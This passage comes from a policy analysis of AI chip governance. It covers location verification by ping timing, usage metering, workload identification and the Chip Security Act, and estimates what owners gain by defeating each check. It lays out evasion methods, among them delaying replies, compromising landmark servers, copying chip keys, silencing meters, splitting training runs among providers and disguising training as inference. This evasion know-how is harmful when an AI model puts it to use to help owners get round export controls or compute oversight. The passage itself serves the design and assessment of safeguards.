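Demand from outside the laboratories makes inference capacity even scarcer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over a tenth of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An owner who could evade a limit on inference would therefore have many customers for the extra capacity.

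It is still easy to read too much into the evidence from research. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the year, so its results may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report had needed human intervention. The evaluator METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. It found 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

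Better evidence would come from giving similar research teams different amounts of inference and comparing how much each improved its training methods. If the improvement kept growing with the number of agents, inference would deserve at least as much protection as the largest run. If it levelled off because the teams had to wait for experiments to finish, chips for experiments would be worth more than chips for agents.

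### A rival's total stock of chips

Chips can be switched from one use to another, which is the main reason to care how many a rival has, whatever they are running. OpenAI provided unusually direct evidence of this flexibility in August 2026. It had restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after finding signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, while computing used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that total use in these workloads fell by only about 2 per cent.

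Restrictions on what chips do also give owners a reason to rearrange the work. Several members of a working group on US export controls warned that if someone can split a sensitive job among roughly ten clusters, regulators may have to set their monitoring thresholds ten times lower (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Military use is also hard to rule out, since Chinese buyers can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. Limiting the stock of chips avoids these problems because the regulator doesn't have to know what each chip is doing. The quantities are large. Some researchers estimated that a US policy from January 2026 would let China buy nearly a million of NVIDIA's H200 chips, over twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

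OpenAI's experience shows that chips barred from one use can be switched to other work, but not that the other work is equally valuable. Its researchers had presumably given those chips to Astra because they expected more value from it than from the alternatives, and only that extra value counts towards G. The restriction also applied to only one class of models. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had temporarily shut down a software service that it used for training in general, and the computing that went to reinforcement learning fell sharply. A function that blocks many uses at once is therefore harder to get round by switching to other work.

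A simple count of chips can mislead in other ways. Cloud partners host some of the leading laboratories' models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a laboratory may be unable to use this capacity for research. A country's chips may also be scattered. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, so many sites of that size could add up to a large stock without making one large training run easy. A count of the chips in a country also leaves out those its companies can rent abroad.

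Developers behind the frontier can also do a lot with a small stock of chips. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025, and OpenAI spent about 23 times as much in 2024. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the closed-weight frontier in cyber capabilities. The strongest evidence for this third position would be a developer that lost access to one important use of its chips, switched them to other work and progressed just as fast. A developer that kept making steady progress as its stock of chips shrank would be evidence against it.

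Evidence from late 2026 has strengthened the case for inference more than for any other use, but mainly for organisations that already have a leading model. An organisation that doesn't have such a model and can't obtain one gains more from a large training run. A government that wants to limit a rival for several years has more reason to watch the total stock of chips, because it can't predict which use will matter most by then.

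### Which functions could stand in the way

Location verification can hinder any of the five uses, but only if the chips are somewhere they should not be, so it does nothing about a forbidden training run in a permitted data centre. Usage metering is most informative about pretraining, because a huge run shows up in the total recorded use. For smaller jobs, a regulator may see how much work a chip has done without learning what the work was for.

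A licence that limits the total amount of work a chip can do, whatever its kind, can restrict any large use, but limiting a chip to approved kinds of work requires a way to identify what it is doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Petrie and colleagues propose a narrower restriction for military uses, under which powerful models would run only on specifically approved devices, such as those in known civilian data centres. This would not restrict models whose weights had already left governed hardware.

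A cluster-size limit obstructs pretraining and can slow the updates in reinforcement learning, but it does not restrict most experiments or running separate copies of a model.

The ratings below are inferences from how each function works. They assume that the function performs as intended and that someone acts on its reports.

| Use | Location verification | Usage metering | Workload licensing | Cluster-size limit |
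|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Partial | Partial | Strong for large runs | Partial |
| Research experiments | Partial | Partial | Strong only with an allowance for all work | Weak |
| Inference, including teams of agents | Partial | Partial | Strong with an allowance or a list of approved models | Weak |
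| Military or surveillance use | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |

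## What is gained by defeating location verification

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of AI chips into countries where US law forbids their sale. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. Together, they would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they all performed like the chips in the running example, they could do about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 11 training runs the size of Grok 4's. However, chips that arrive in separate lots are unlikely to end up in one cluster.

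The estimate is rough because nobody can count the chips smuggled undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. The true total is twice the known one if investigators have found half of the smuggling, and ten times the known one if they have found a tenth.

Some known deals are about as large as the cluster in the running example. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced routes into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. A chip often passes from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then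 a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

### How a timed reply limits distance

GPS may seem the obvious way to locate a chip, but an attacker can fake its signals for as little as $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Satellite signals may also fail to reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS prefers to measure how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back, a method known as ping-based location verification. A simple version works as follows:

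1. Before export, the manufacturer records the chip's public key, and a registry links that key to the place where the buyer may use the chip.
2. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number called a challenge and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot have prepared the reply in advance.
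5. The landmark works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled in that time.

The last step uses the formula

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 ms, the message travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip also needs some of that time to sign the challenge. If signing takes 1 ms, the chip is within 900 km.

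How useful location verification is depends on where the landmark is. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a 10 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore easily rules out China. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.3 ms. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 km) for the best accuracy available. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

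A fast reply proves that the key is nearby, but a slow reply may come from a distant key, a roundabout route or a congested network. Whether an unclear location helps the owner therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the owner must produce a fast reply from an approved area, a slow reply counts as a failure. If the regulator investigates only chips that appear to be in China, an owner can avoid investigation by making a chip's location unclear.

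NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool also uses reply times, combined with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use the tool but gave no starting date.

### Timing, landmarks and copied keys

An attacker can easily delay a chip's replies, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Timing attacks are therefore most useful against systems that estimate distance from typical internet delays. IAPS warns that private fibre lines can carry messages faster than such a system expects, because the traffic avoids congestion and detours. If the verifier assumed that messages cover only 100 km per millisecond, it would conclude that a chip whose reply took 10 ms (5 ms each way) was within 500 km, when the chip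 could be 1,000 km away. A very cautious verifier would allow for radio links by using the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, and would conclude only that the chip was within 1,500 km. To carry out a timing attack, the owner needs to alter only the network connection at each site, not the chips.

An attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify the location measurement by reporting a fast reply from every chip that relies on that server, so one altered server could hide thousands of chips. A regulator can require several landmarks to agree, but the attacker would then need to control perhaps only three or four. CSET recommends that the landmarks be run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A chip company would have a conflict of interest if it ran them, since reporting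 honestly might lose it a customer.

Copied chip keys are harder to deal with, because a computer near the landmark that holds a copy of a chip's key can sign the challenge promptly while the chip itself is thousands of kilometres away. The timing is genuine, but the landmark has measured the distance to that computer instead of the chip. If every chip has its own key, the owner has to extract 10,000 keys to hide 10,000 chips, but fewer if chips share keys.

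Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. This fingerprint is a pattern in the chip's physical behaviour that differs slightly even between chips of the same model. Building a second chip with the same pattern would be much harder than copying a key. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

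This is a promising answer to copied keys, but small tests are weak evidence that a system could recognise a million chips. Even 100 independent trials without an error would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true error rate of about 3 per cent, or about 300 mistakes among 10,000 chips. A practical system would also need to recognise a chip after years of heavy use and tell a live measurement from a recording, and it would still depend on honest landmarks.

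### The value of staying hidden

Faking a diverted chip's location helps hide it from the authorities, which makes them less likely to take it away. It gives the owner no additional computing, because the chip runs at full speed whether or not anyone knows where it is.

Suppose the owner in the running example has moved its 10,000 chips, without permission, to a country whose authorities would seize them if they knew. Without location verification, the owner has a 10 per cent chance of losing the chips in a given year. Verification raises this to 60 per cent, and a successful spoof (a faked location) brings it back down to 10 per cent. A year of the chips' work is worth $175 million, so the gain is

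G = (0.60 − 0.10) × $175 million = about $88 million

This is the most that the spoof could be worth in one year's computing, because the formula treats every seizure as happening on the first day. If seizures came halfway through the year on average, the gain would be $44 million. A seizure also deprives the owner of the chips' computing in later years. Measured against the chips' purchase price of $300 million, the same 50 percentage points are worth $150 million. Adding the two figures would count this year's computing twice, because the purchase price already reflects it.

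The next table divides the $88 million by the number of devices each attack involves. It assumes one site, three landmarks that must agree, and a separate key for every chip. It excludes development costs and any extra penalty for cheating.

| Attack | What the attacker must alter or copy | Number | Minimum cost per device that deters the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The site's network connection | 1 | $88 million |
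| Landmark servers | Every landmark that must agree | 3 | $29 million |
| Copied keys | The key of each chip | 10,000 | $8,800 |

A chipmaker could plausibly make a key cost more than $8,800 to extract, especially if failed attempts destroy a $30,000 chip. Nobody can make a network connection cost $88 million to alter, but a verifier that relies only on the physical speed limit of signals has little need to protect the connection. Physical locks worth $29 million per landmark server are not feasible, so the landmarks' operator would have to rely on audits, independent staff and comparisons between servers.

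The owner also can't save much money by copying only some of the keys. If 500 of the 10,000 chips stop replying, that may reveal the whole site. The owner could explain a few missing replies as breakdowns, but a regulator who knows the normal failure rate would notice hundreds.

The example so far has assumed that somebody can seize the chips. US authorities usually can't reach a company in China that already has its chips, so the company can keep them off the outside network and ignore the challenges. It then gains almost nothing from spoofing, and location verification hardly affects it.

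The middleman is in a different position, because chips that stop replying can lead investigators back to whoever bought them. Suppose a middleman earns $3,000 in profit on each chip and sells 10,000 a year, for a total of $30 million. If the first 2,500 chips stop replying and the supplier then refuses to sell the middleman any more, the profit falls to $7.5 million. A spoof that keeps the business open for the rest of the year is therefore worth up to $22.5 million, or $2,250 for each of the 10,000 chips. The final user may also be willing to pay towards the spoof, since it presumably wants more chips next year.

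IAPS thinks delay-based checks would probably dissuade most adversaries from trying to spoof a location, and that adding a central chip registry would make spoofing at scale impractical for most attackers other than states. This is plausible for middlemen with a few thousand dollars at stake per chip. It is less reassuring about a state that wants to keep getting chips for military reasons, and IAPS says that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the measurements.

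### When a failed check disables the chip

IAPS also discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. Printer companies already do something similar with ink cartridges that work only in certain regions. A milder lock would leave the chip running but slow its links to other chips until the owner had explained the failed location check.

With a lock of either kind, spoofing the location lets the owner use the chips' full computing power as well as hide where they are. The table compares an owner whose chips could be seized with one beyond the reach of the authorities. It assumes that slower links would reduce the value of the chips' work by 40 per cent and that a disabled chip is worthless.

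| Effect of a failed check | Gain to an owner who risks seizure | Gain to an owner beyond reach |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator receives a report | $88 million | About $0 |
| The chip's links slow down | $116 million | $70 million |
| The chip stops working | $158 million | $175 million |

If location verification disables chips rather than only reporting them, the gain from defeating it rises by about 80 per cent for an owner who risks seizure. For an owner whose chips can't be seized, the gain rises from almost nothing to the full value of the chips, or $17,500 each. Region locking would therefore affect the openly adversarial users whom a reporting system can't, but it would also give them a reason to attack the lock.

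An owner might not attack the location check at all, because one who could keep the chip running after a failed check would not need to fake its position. The designer therefore also has to protect the lock that disables the chip, much as with a workload licence that expires when the owner can't prove the chip's location.

A lock also makes errors expensive for honest owners. If a broken network link disabled all 10,000 chips for a day, the owner would lose $480,000 worth of work. The designer could allow a 30-day grace period, but this would give a smuggler $14.4 million worth of computing. If the smuggler could restart the grace period with one successful spoof a month, the lock would achieve very little. Landmarks would also become targets for sabotage, since a rival who took them offline for long enough could stop other people's chips.

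### What CSET's simulation found

CSET's September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed assessment of whether such checks are worth their cost. It compared five broad categories of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

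The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of inspections and pings in each and the number of diverted chips each method should detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of these scenarios.

The result holds in all 10 million scenarios, so it is fairly robust to the choice of assumptions. But the scenarios are not observations of smugglers, and they compare only how many chips each method finds for the money. Feldgoise said that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know how much. The study therefore doesn't directly support the 60 per cent chance of seizure assumed in the running example.

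Someone would also have to follow up the leads from location verification, and CSET recommends physical inspections for this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of BIS as extremely constrained, so false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million chips abroad, and 1 per cent of the rest fail a check because of a technical fault. Even if the system caught every diverted chip, about half of the chips it flagged would not have been diverted.

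IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. For a policy covering all exports, CSET's judgement that the cost is "non-trivial" is safer, because besides pinging the chips, someone has to keep track of where each one should be, even after several resales. CSET recommends giving this job to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones.

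### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, the defence bill had not yet passed, and its text was due for release within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

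*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It may consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security, so the department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of pings.

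A separate rule, due by the same deadline, would require someone to notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. The rule would also cover evidence of tampering and allow reasonable time for repairs. An owner who merely disconnected a chip could trigger a report, because the mechanism would have failed to confirm that the chip had stayed out of those countries.

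The provisions that Rehman quotes neither require a chip to stop working after a failed check nor forbid it. The act defines a mechanism broadly, but the mechanism's stated purpose is verification, so an order to disable chips would probably need a generous reading of the act. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. His plan suggests that he does not expect the present act to provide for such a check.

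Supporters mostly argue that BIS can't enforce rules on where chips go without knowing where they are. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) calls for verifying that exports go where they should rather than trusting that they do, although GeoComply sells location checks and would presumably benefit. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

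The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that tracking is feasible and objected in March that the mandates were "new" and "untested". NVIDIA's tool makes the doubt about feasibility less convincing, but it is still fair to call tracking untested against owners who try to fake their chips' location.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* doubts that real-time tracking can work at scale and adds that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American company, or it may belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. Better ping timing would not distinguish the two, because the chip is in Singapore in both cases. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions and whether foreign customers would still trust American technology.

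Rehman, who has no legal background, makes the opposite complaint that the bill is too slow and too lenient. It doesn't require periodic inspections to be random, so a cheat might have time to move the evidence. The May 2025 version also gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, half of what the committee's version allows. If the act became law in December 2026 with the longer deadlines, basic checks could wait until December 2027. The department would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and until the end of 2030 to require them. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that would take about a year to put into practice, so the first deadline at least looks realistic. The rules would do little about chips that smugglers already have, since those left the country without any such mechanism.

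The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, could affect how much an owner gains by defeating the checks. It would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, which is an alternative to smuggling. Suppose the owner in the example could leave its chips in a permitted country and earn $140 million a year, or 80 per cent of their full value, by letting a Chinese customer use them over the internet. Moving the chips and faking their location would bring in $158 million after allowing for the remaining 10 per cent risk of seizure, only about $18 million more. If the new law prevented remote use, the owner's best option without a spoof would be to move the chips anyway and accept a 60 per cent risk of losing them, which is worth $70 million. The gain from the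 spoof would then be $88 million again, about five times as much.

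## What is gained by defeating usage metering

Defeating usage metering lets a chip's owner escape any rule that depends on the meter's count, such as a requirement to report training certain models. That is the only gain, since the chip doesn't run any faster. Metering could reveal unreported training that location checks miss, because a chip in a permitted country passes those checks whatever it is training.

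### What a meter can count

Counting operations would match the legal thresholds most closely, because those are in FLOP. A meter could also count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, but it would count cycles spent waiting for data the same as cycles spent multiplying. Traffic to and from the chip's memory better indicates how busy the chip is, though programs differ in how much work they do on each piece of data. Energy is the easiest of the four to measure from outside the chip.

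*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruder method that needs no meter on the chip. A cloud company multiplies the number of chips a customer rents by their top speed and by the rental time, which it already knows from billing. The 10,000 chips in the running example could do at most 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, or 10^25 at 40 per cent of top speed. The assumed percentage matters a great deal, because chips actually run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of top speed, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

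Electricity use narrows this range but doesn't settle the figure, because moving data also takes power and a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to its operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an example of how an owner could exploit this. Suppose one server's power readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's readings fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An owner who ran 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could report 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, and the power readings would still match. The verifier can prevent this by assuming that the owner gave each server the job it does best.

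A chip owner can understate useful training even when the count of operations is exact, because training programs often do the same calculation twice. The forward pass produces the model's predictions, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes about twice as many operations. To save memory, a program may discard results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total number of operations by about a third. An owner who repeated nothing, but claimed to have repeated every forward pass, could therefore report 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP of useful training as 10^25 FLOP.

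### Signing and adding up the counts

In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip signs its readings with its secret key, as it would any other attestation. The regulator has to avoid counting the same work twice when it combines the readings. A simple solution is for each chip to report a running total that can only go up. The regulator then keeps the highest total from each chip, and any work in a missing report is included in the next one.

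A running total leaves out the work of any chip that never reports. O'Gara and colleagues warn that owners could report selectively unless the regulator knows which chips belong to the cluster. An owner with 10,000 chips who declares only 1,000 can hide 90 per cent of the work without tampering with a meter. Metering therefore depends on a complete register of chips, much as location verification does.

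### Counters made for debugging

NVIDIA's GPUs already report readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds through the company's management software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second without measurably slowing the chips. More detailed counters can track individual parts of a program, but reading them with NVIDIA's profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, which rules out continuous use.

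Engineers who read these counters while debugging usually work for the chip's owner or rent the chip. They have no reason to falsify the readings, so the counters' designers had little need to protect the counters from the owner. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that software under the operator's control reads the counters. That software could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while another job runs.

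Ansari compares these counters with two purpose-built designs. The first meters usage with the thousands of small security blocks from the off-switch design, which could also draw down a licence allowance. Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100, but they would be exposed across the chip. The second puts the meter in a guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

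A regulator who trusts neither the firmware nor the counters might still learn something from how quickly a chip responds. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests such measurements, which change when other work competes for the chip or its memory. They can indicate that a chip is busy, but not how many operations it has performed.

### The thresholds in law

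Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main legal thresholds for training compute.

| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing | Enacted in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted in 2025 |
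| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Regulators still rely on developers' own usage figures, so a dishonest developer can report a lower number. Attacking a meter becomes worthwhile only once regulators check those figures against it.

The gain then depends on what the rules impose above the threshold. The duties in the table cost money and may delay a release, but they don't forbid the model. A ban would give owners a much stronger reason to cheat. Rahman discusses a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the owner in the example would reach in about three days.

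### Hiding nine-tenths of a training run

The owner's 10,000 chips pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 289. To make the longer run, which uses $139 million worth of chip time, look like the shorter one, the owner has to hide 90 per cent of the work. It can do this by stopping about 9,000 meters from reporting or by making all 10,000 report a tenth of the true figure. If it can falsify the combined total instead, it needs to alter only one record.

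The next table gives the minimum cost per device that would deter each attack under two hypothetical rules. Under the first, the attack lets the owner avoid duties that would have cost it $5 million. The second is a treaty that bans training above 10^25 FLOP. The forbidden model is worth $300 million to the owner, but the chips could have earned $139 million on permitted work, so the gain is $161 million. The table leaves out penalties and the cost of developing the attack.

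| Attack | Devices or records altered | Avoiding $5 million in duties | Evading a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence most of the meters | 9,000 | $560 | $17,900 |
| Make every meter under-report | 10,000 | $500 | $16,100 |
| Falsify the combined total | 1 | $5 million | $161 million |

Altering so many chips would also be hard to keep secret. Even if inspectors had only an independent one in 1,000 chance of detecting each altered chip, an owner who altered 9,000 would have about a one in 8,000 chance of going unnoticed.

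Falsifying the total usage looks far more attractive to an attacker than falsifying one chip's report, but good record-keeping can prevent it more cheaply than physical protection can. If the regulator keeps every chip's signed report and adds them up itself, a dishonest server between the chips and the regulator can only leave reports out, and the regulator would find the missing ones by checking a register of chips. The regulator's own computer still needs protection, but it is at least outside the chip owner's building.

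Under-reporting on every chip leaves no gaps. Each chip would appear to have run at 4 per cent of its top speed instead of 40, which is low but within the range for real work. To catch this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes assuming that the owner's declared work ran efficiently and asking what the chips did with the rest of their time. The calculation is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × efficient share of top speed)

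A declared run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed accounts for about 6.9 million chip-hours. The owner's chips were active for 69 million, so the owner would have to explain the other 62 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets a similar test, under which a data centre has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

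To pass this test, the owner would also have to falsify the record of active hours, which might come from separate electricity meters on the servers. However, an honest owner whose programs ran at only 20 per cent of top speed could explain just half of its chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests helping such owners run their programs more efficiently.

### Splitting a run among providers

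An owner can also leave the meters intact and divide the work among cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. The owner can run the pieces one after another, with each company passing on a partly trained model, or run them in parallel and exchange updates. Eleven pieces of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would add up to about 10^26 FLOP, which would put the finished model above the EU's threshold, but no single company would have seen enough of the work to know.

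Splitting the run across chips rented from several companies greatly reduces the gain from tampering. Suppose the owner could rent those chips at $2 an hour, rent out its own at the same price, and spend an extra $10 million on moving the run between companies. Tampering would save it only $10 million, or about $1,100 for each of the 9,000 meters, even under the ban. Stronger meters would do little good until the regulator had dealt with splitting.

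Seferis and Fist think detecting forbidden training runs is probably feasible if cloud companies identify their customers and share records of large jobs. Their method adds up each customer's jobs and flags any customer whose total is too large or grows too fast. A forbidden run that stayed under the speed limit would take at least three years, by which time they expect the frontier to have advanced. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because an owner can add fake activity but can't reduce the number of operations that training requires.

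The speed limit is practical for very large runs but awkward for smaller ones. Doing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 2,600 of the chips in the example, and few customers rent that many. Doing 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes only about 260, so a limit set there would lead to inspections of many ordinary businesses. The method also relies on cloud companies' records, so it doesn't cover owners who train on their own chips.

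Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method could fail if the parallel pieces hardly needed to communicate, but they considered this unlikely, partly because the experiments they cite used models of at most 1 billion parameters (weights). However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) later reported that the model INTELLECT-1 trained over the internet while exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as in one cluster, and does not consider this a major barrier. He suggests remedies including registering clusters by their total memory as well as their speed, tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

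### Distillation and inference

Ansari names distillation as another way around a compute threshold. The developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with much less training. If someone else has spent 10^26 FLOP on the large model, a developer might train its imitator with less than 10^25 FLOP and report the figure honestly. Whether this is legal depends on whether the rule counts the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation doesn't help a developer who wants to be ahead of everyone else, because it requires a better model to imitate.

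The thresholds count only training, so a developer can get around them by moving work to inference: training a smaller model and running it longer on each problem after release. An accurate meter would record all this work, but most of it would not count toward the thresholds. Scher and Thiergart accept that international agreements may eventually have to cover inference as well as pretraining.

A dishonest owner could also do the forbidden training and call it inference. The owner would truthfully report all 10^26 FLOP but claim that only a tenth was used for training. Making meters harder to alter would not prevent this, so the regulator needs some way to tell training from inference.

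### Telling training from other work

Ansari takes the figure of 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training from Heim and colleagues, who cite *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022). The original experiment tested whether software could identify which of 26 types of neural network was running. Its data came from 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer, all of which were AI training, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The experiment therefore didn't test whether the software could distinguish training from inference or from other work such as weather forecasting, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

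Two studies from 2026 provide more relevant evidence. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then completed five rounds of devising disguises and retraining the software to detect them. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises that the software had not been trained on.

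Even a 43 per cent detection rate could be enough to expose a large training run. If the owner claimed that 9,000 chips used for training were doing inference, the software would flag about 3,870 of them. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work, so 9,000 chips that really were doing inference would produce about 275 alarms. This assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful when thousands of chips run the same program. An unusual but legitimate program might set off alarms on all of them.

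All of these results depend on readings that haven't been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware stops the owner from altering the counters or sending invented data. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the counters by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. After they trained their software on other disguises, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training hidden by three of the four methods they tried. For the fourth, which mixes light fine-tuning with inference, detection ranged from 48 to 88 per cent until they added another rule, which raised it to at least 98 per cent.

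The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. With the same slowdowns, the owner's 289-day run would take 402 to 942 days and use $193 million to $452 million of chip time. A model worth $300 million would then bring in at most $107 million more than permitted work, and under the slowest disguise the owner would lose money. These slowdowns come from fine-tuning on a single chip, so they are only a rough guide to pretraining on thousands. An outside probe also requires access to the building and probably continuous monitoring, so it is better suited to a treaty than to routine regulation.

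### Recording what leaves the data centre

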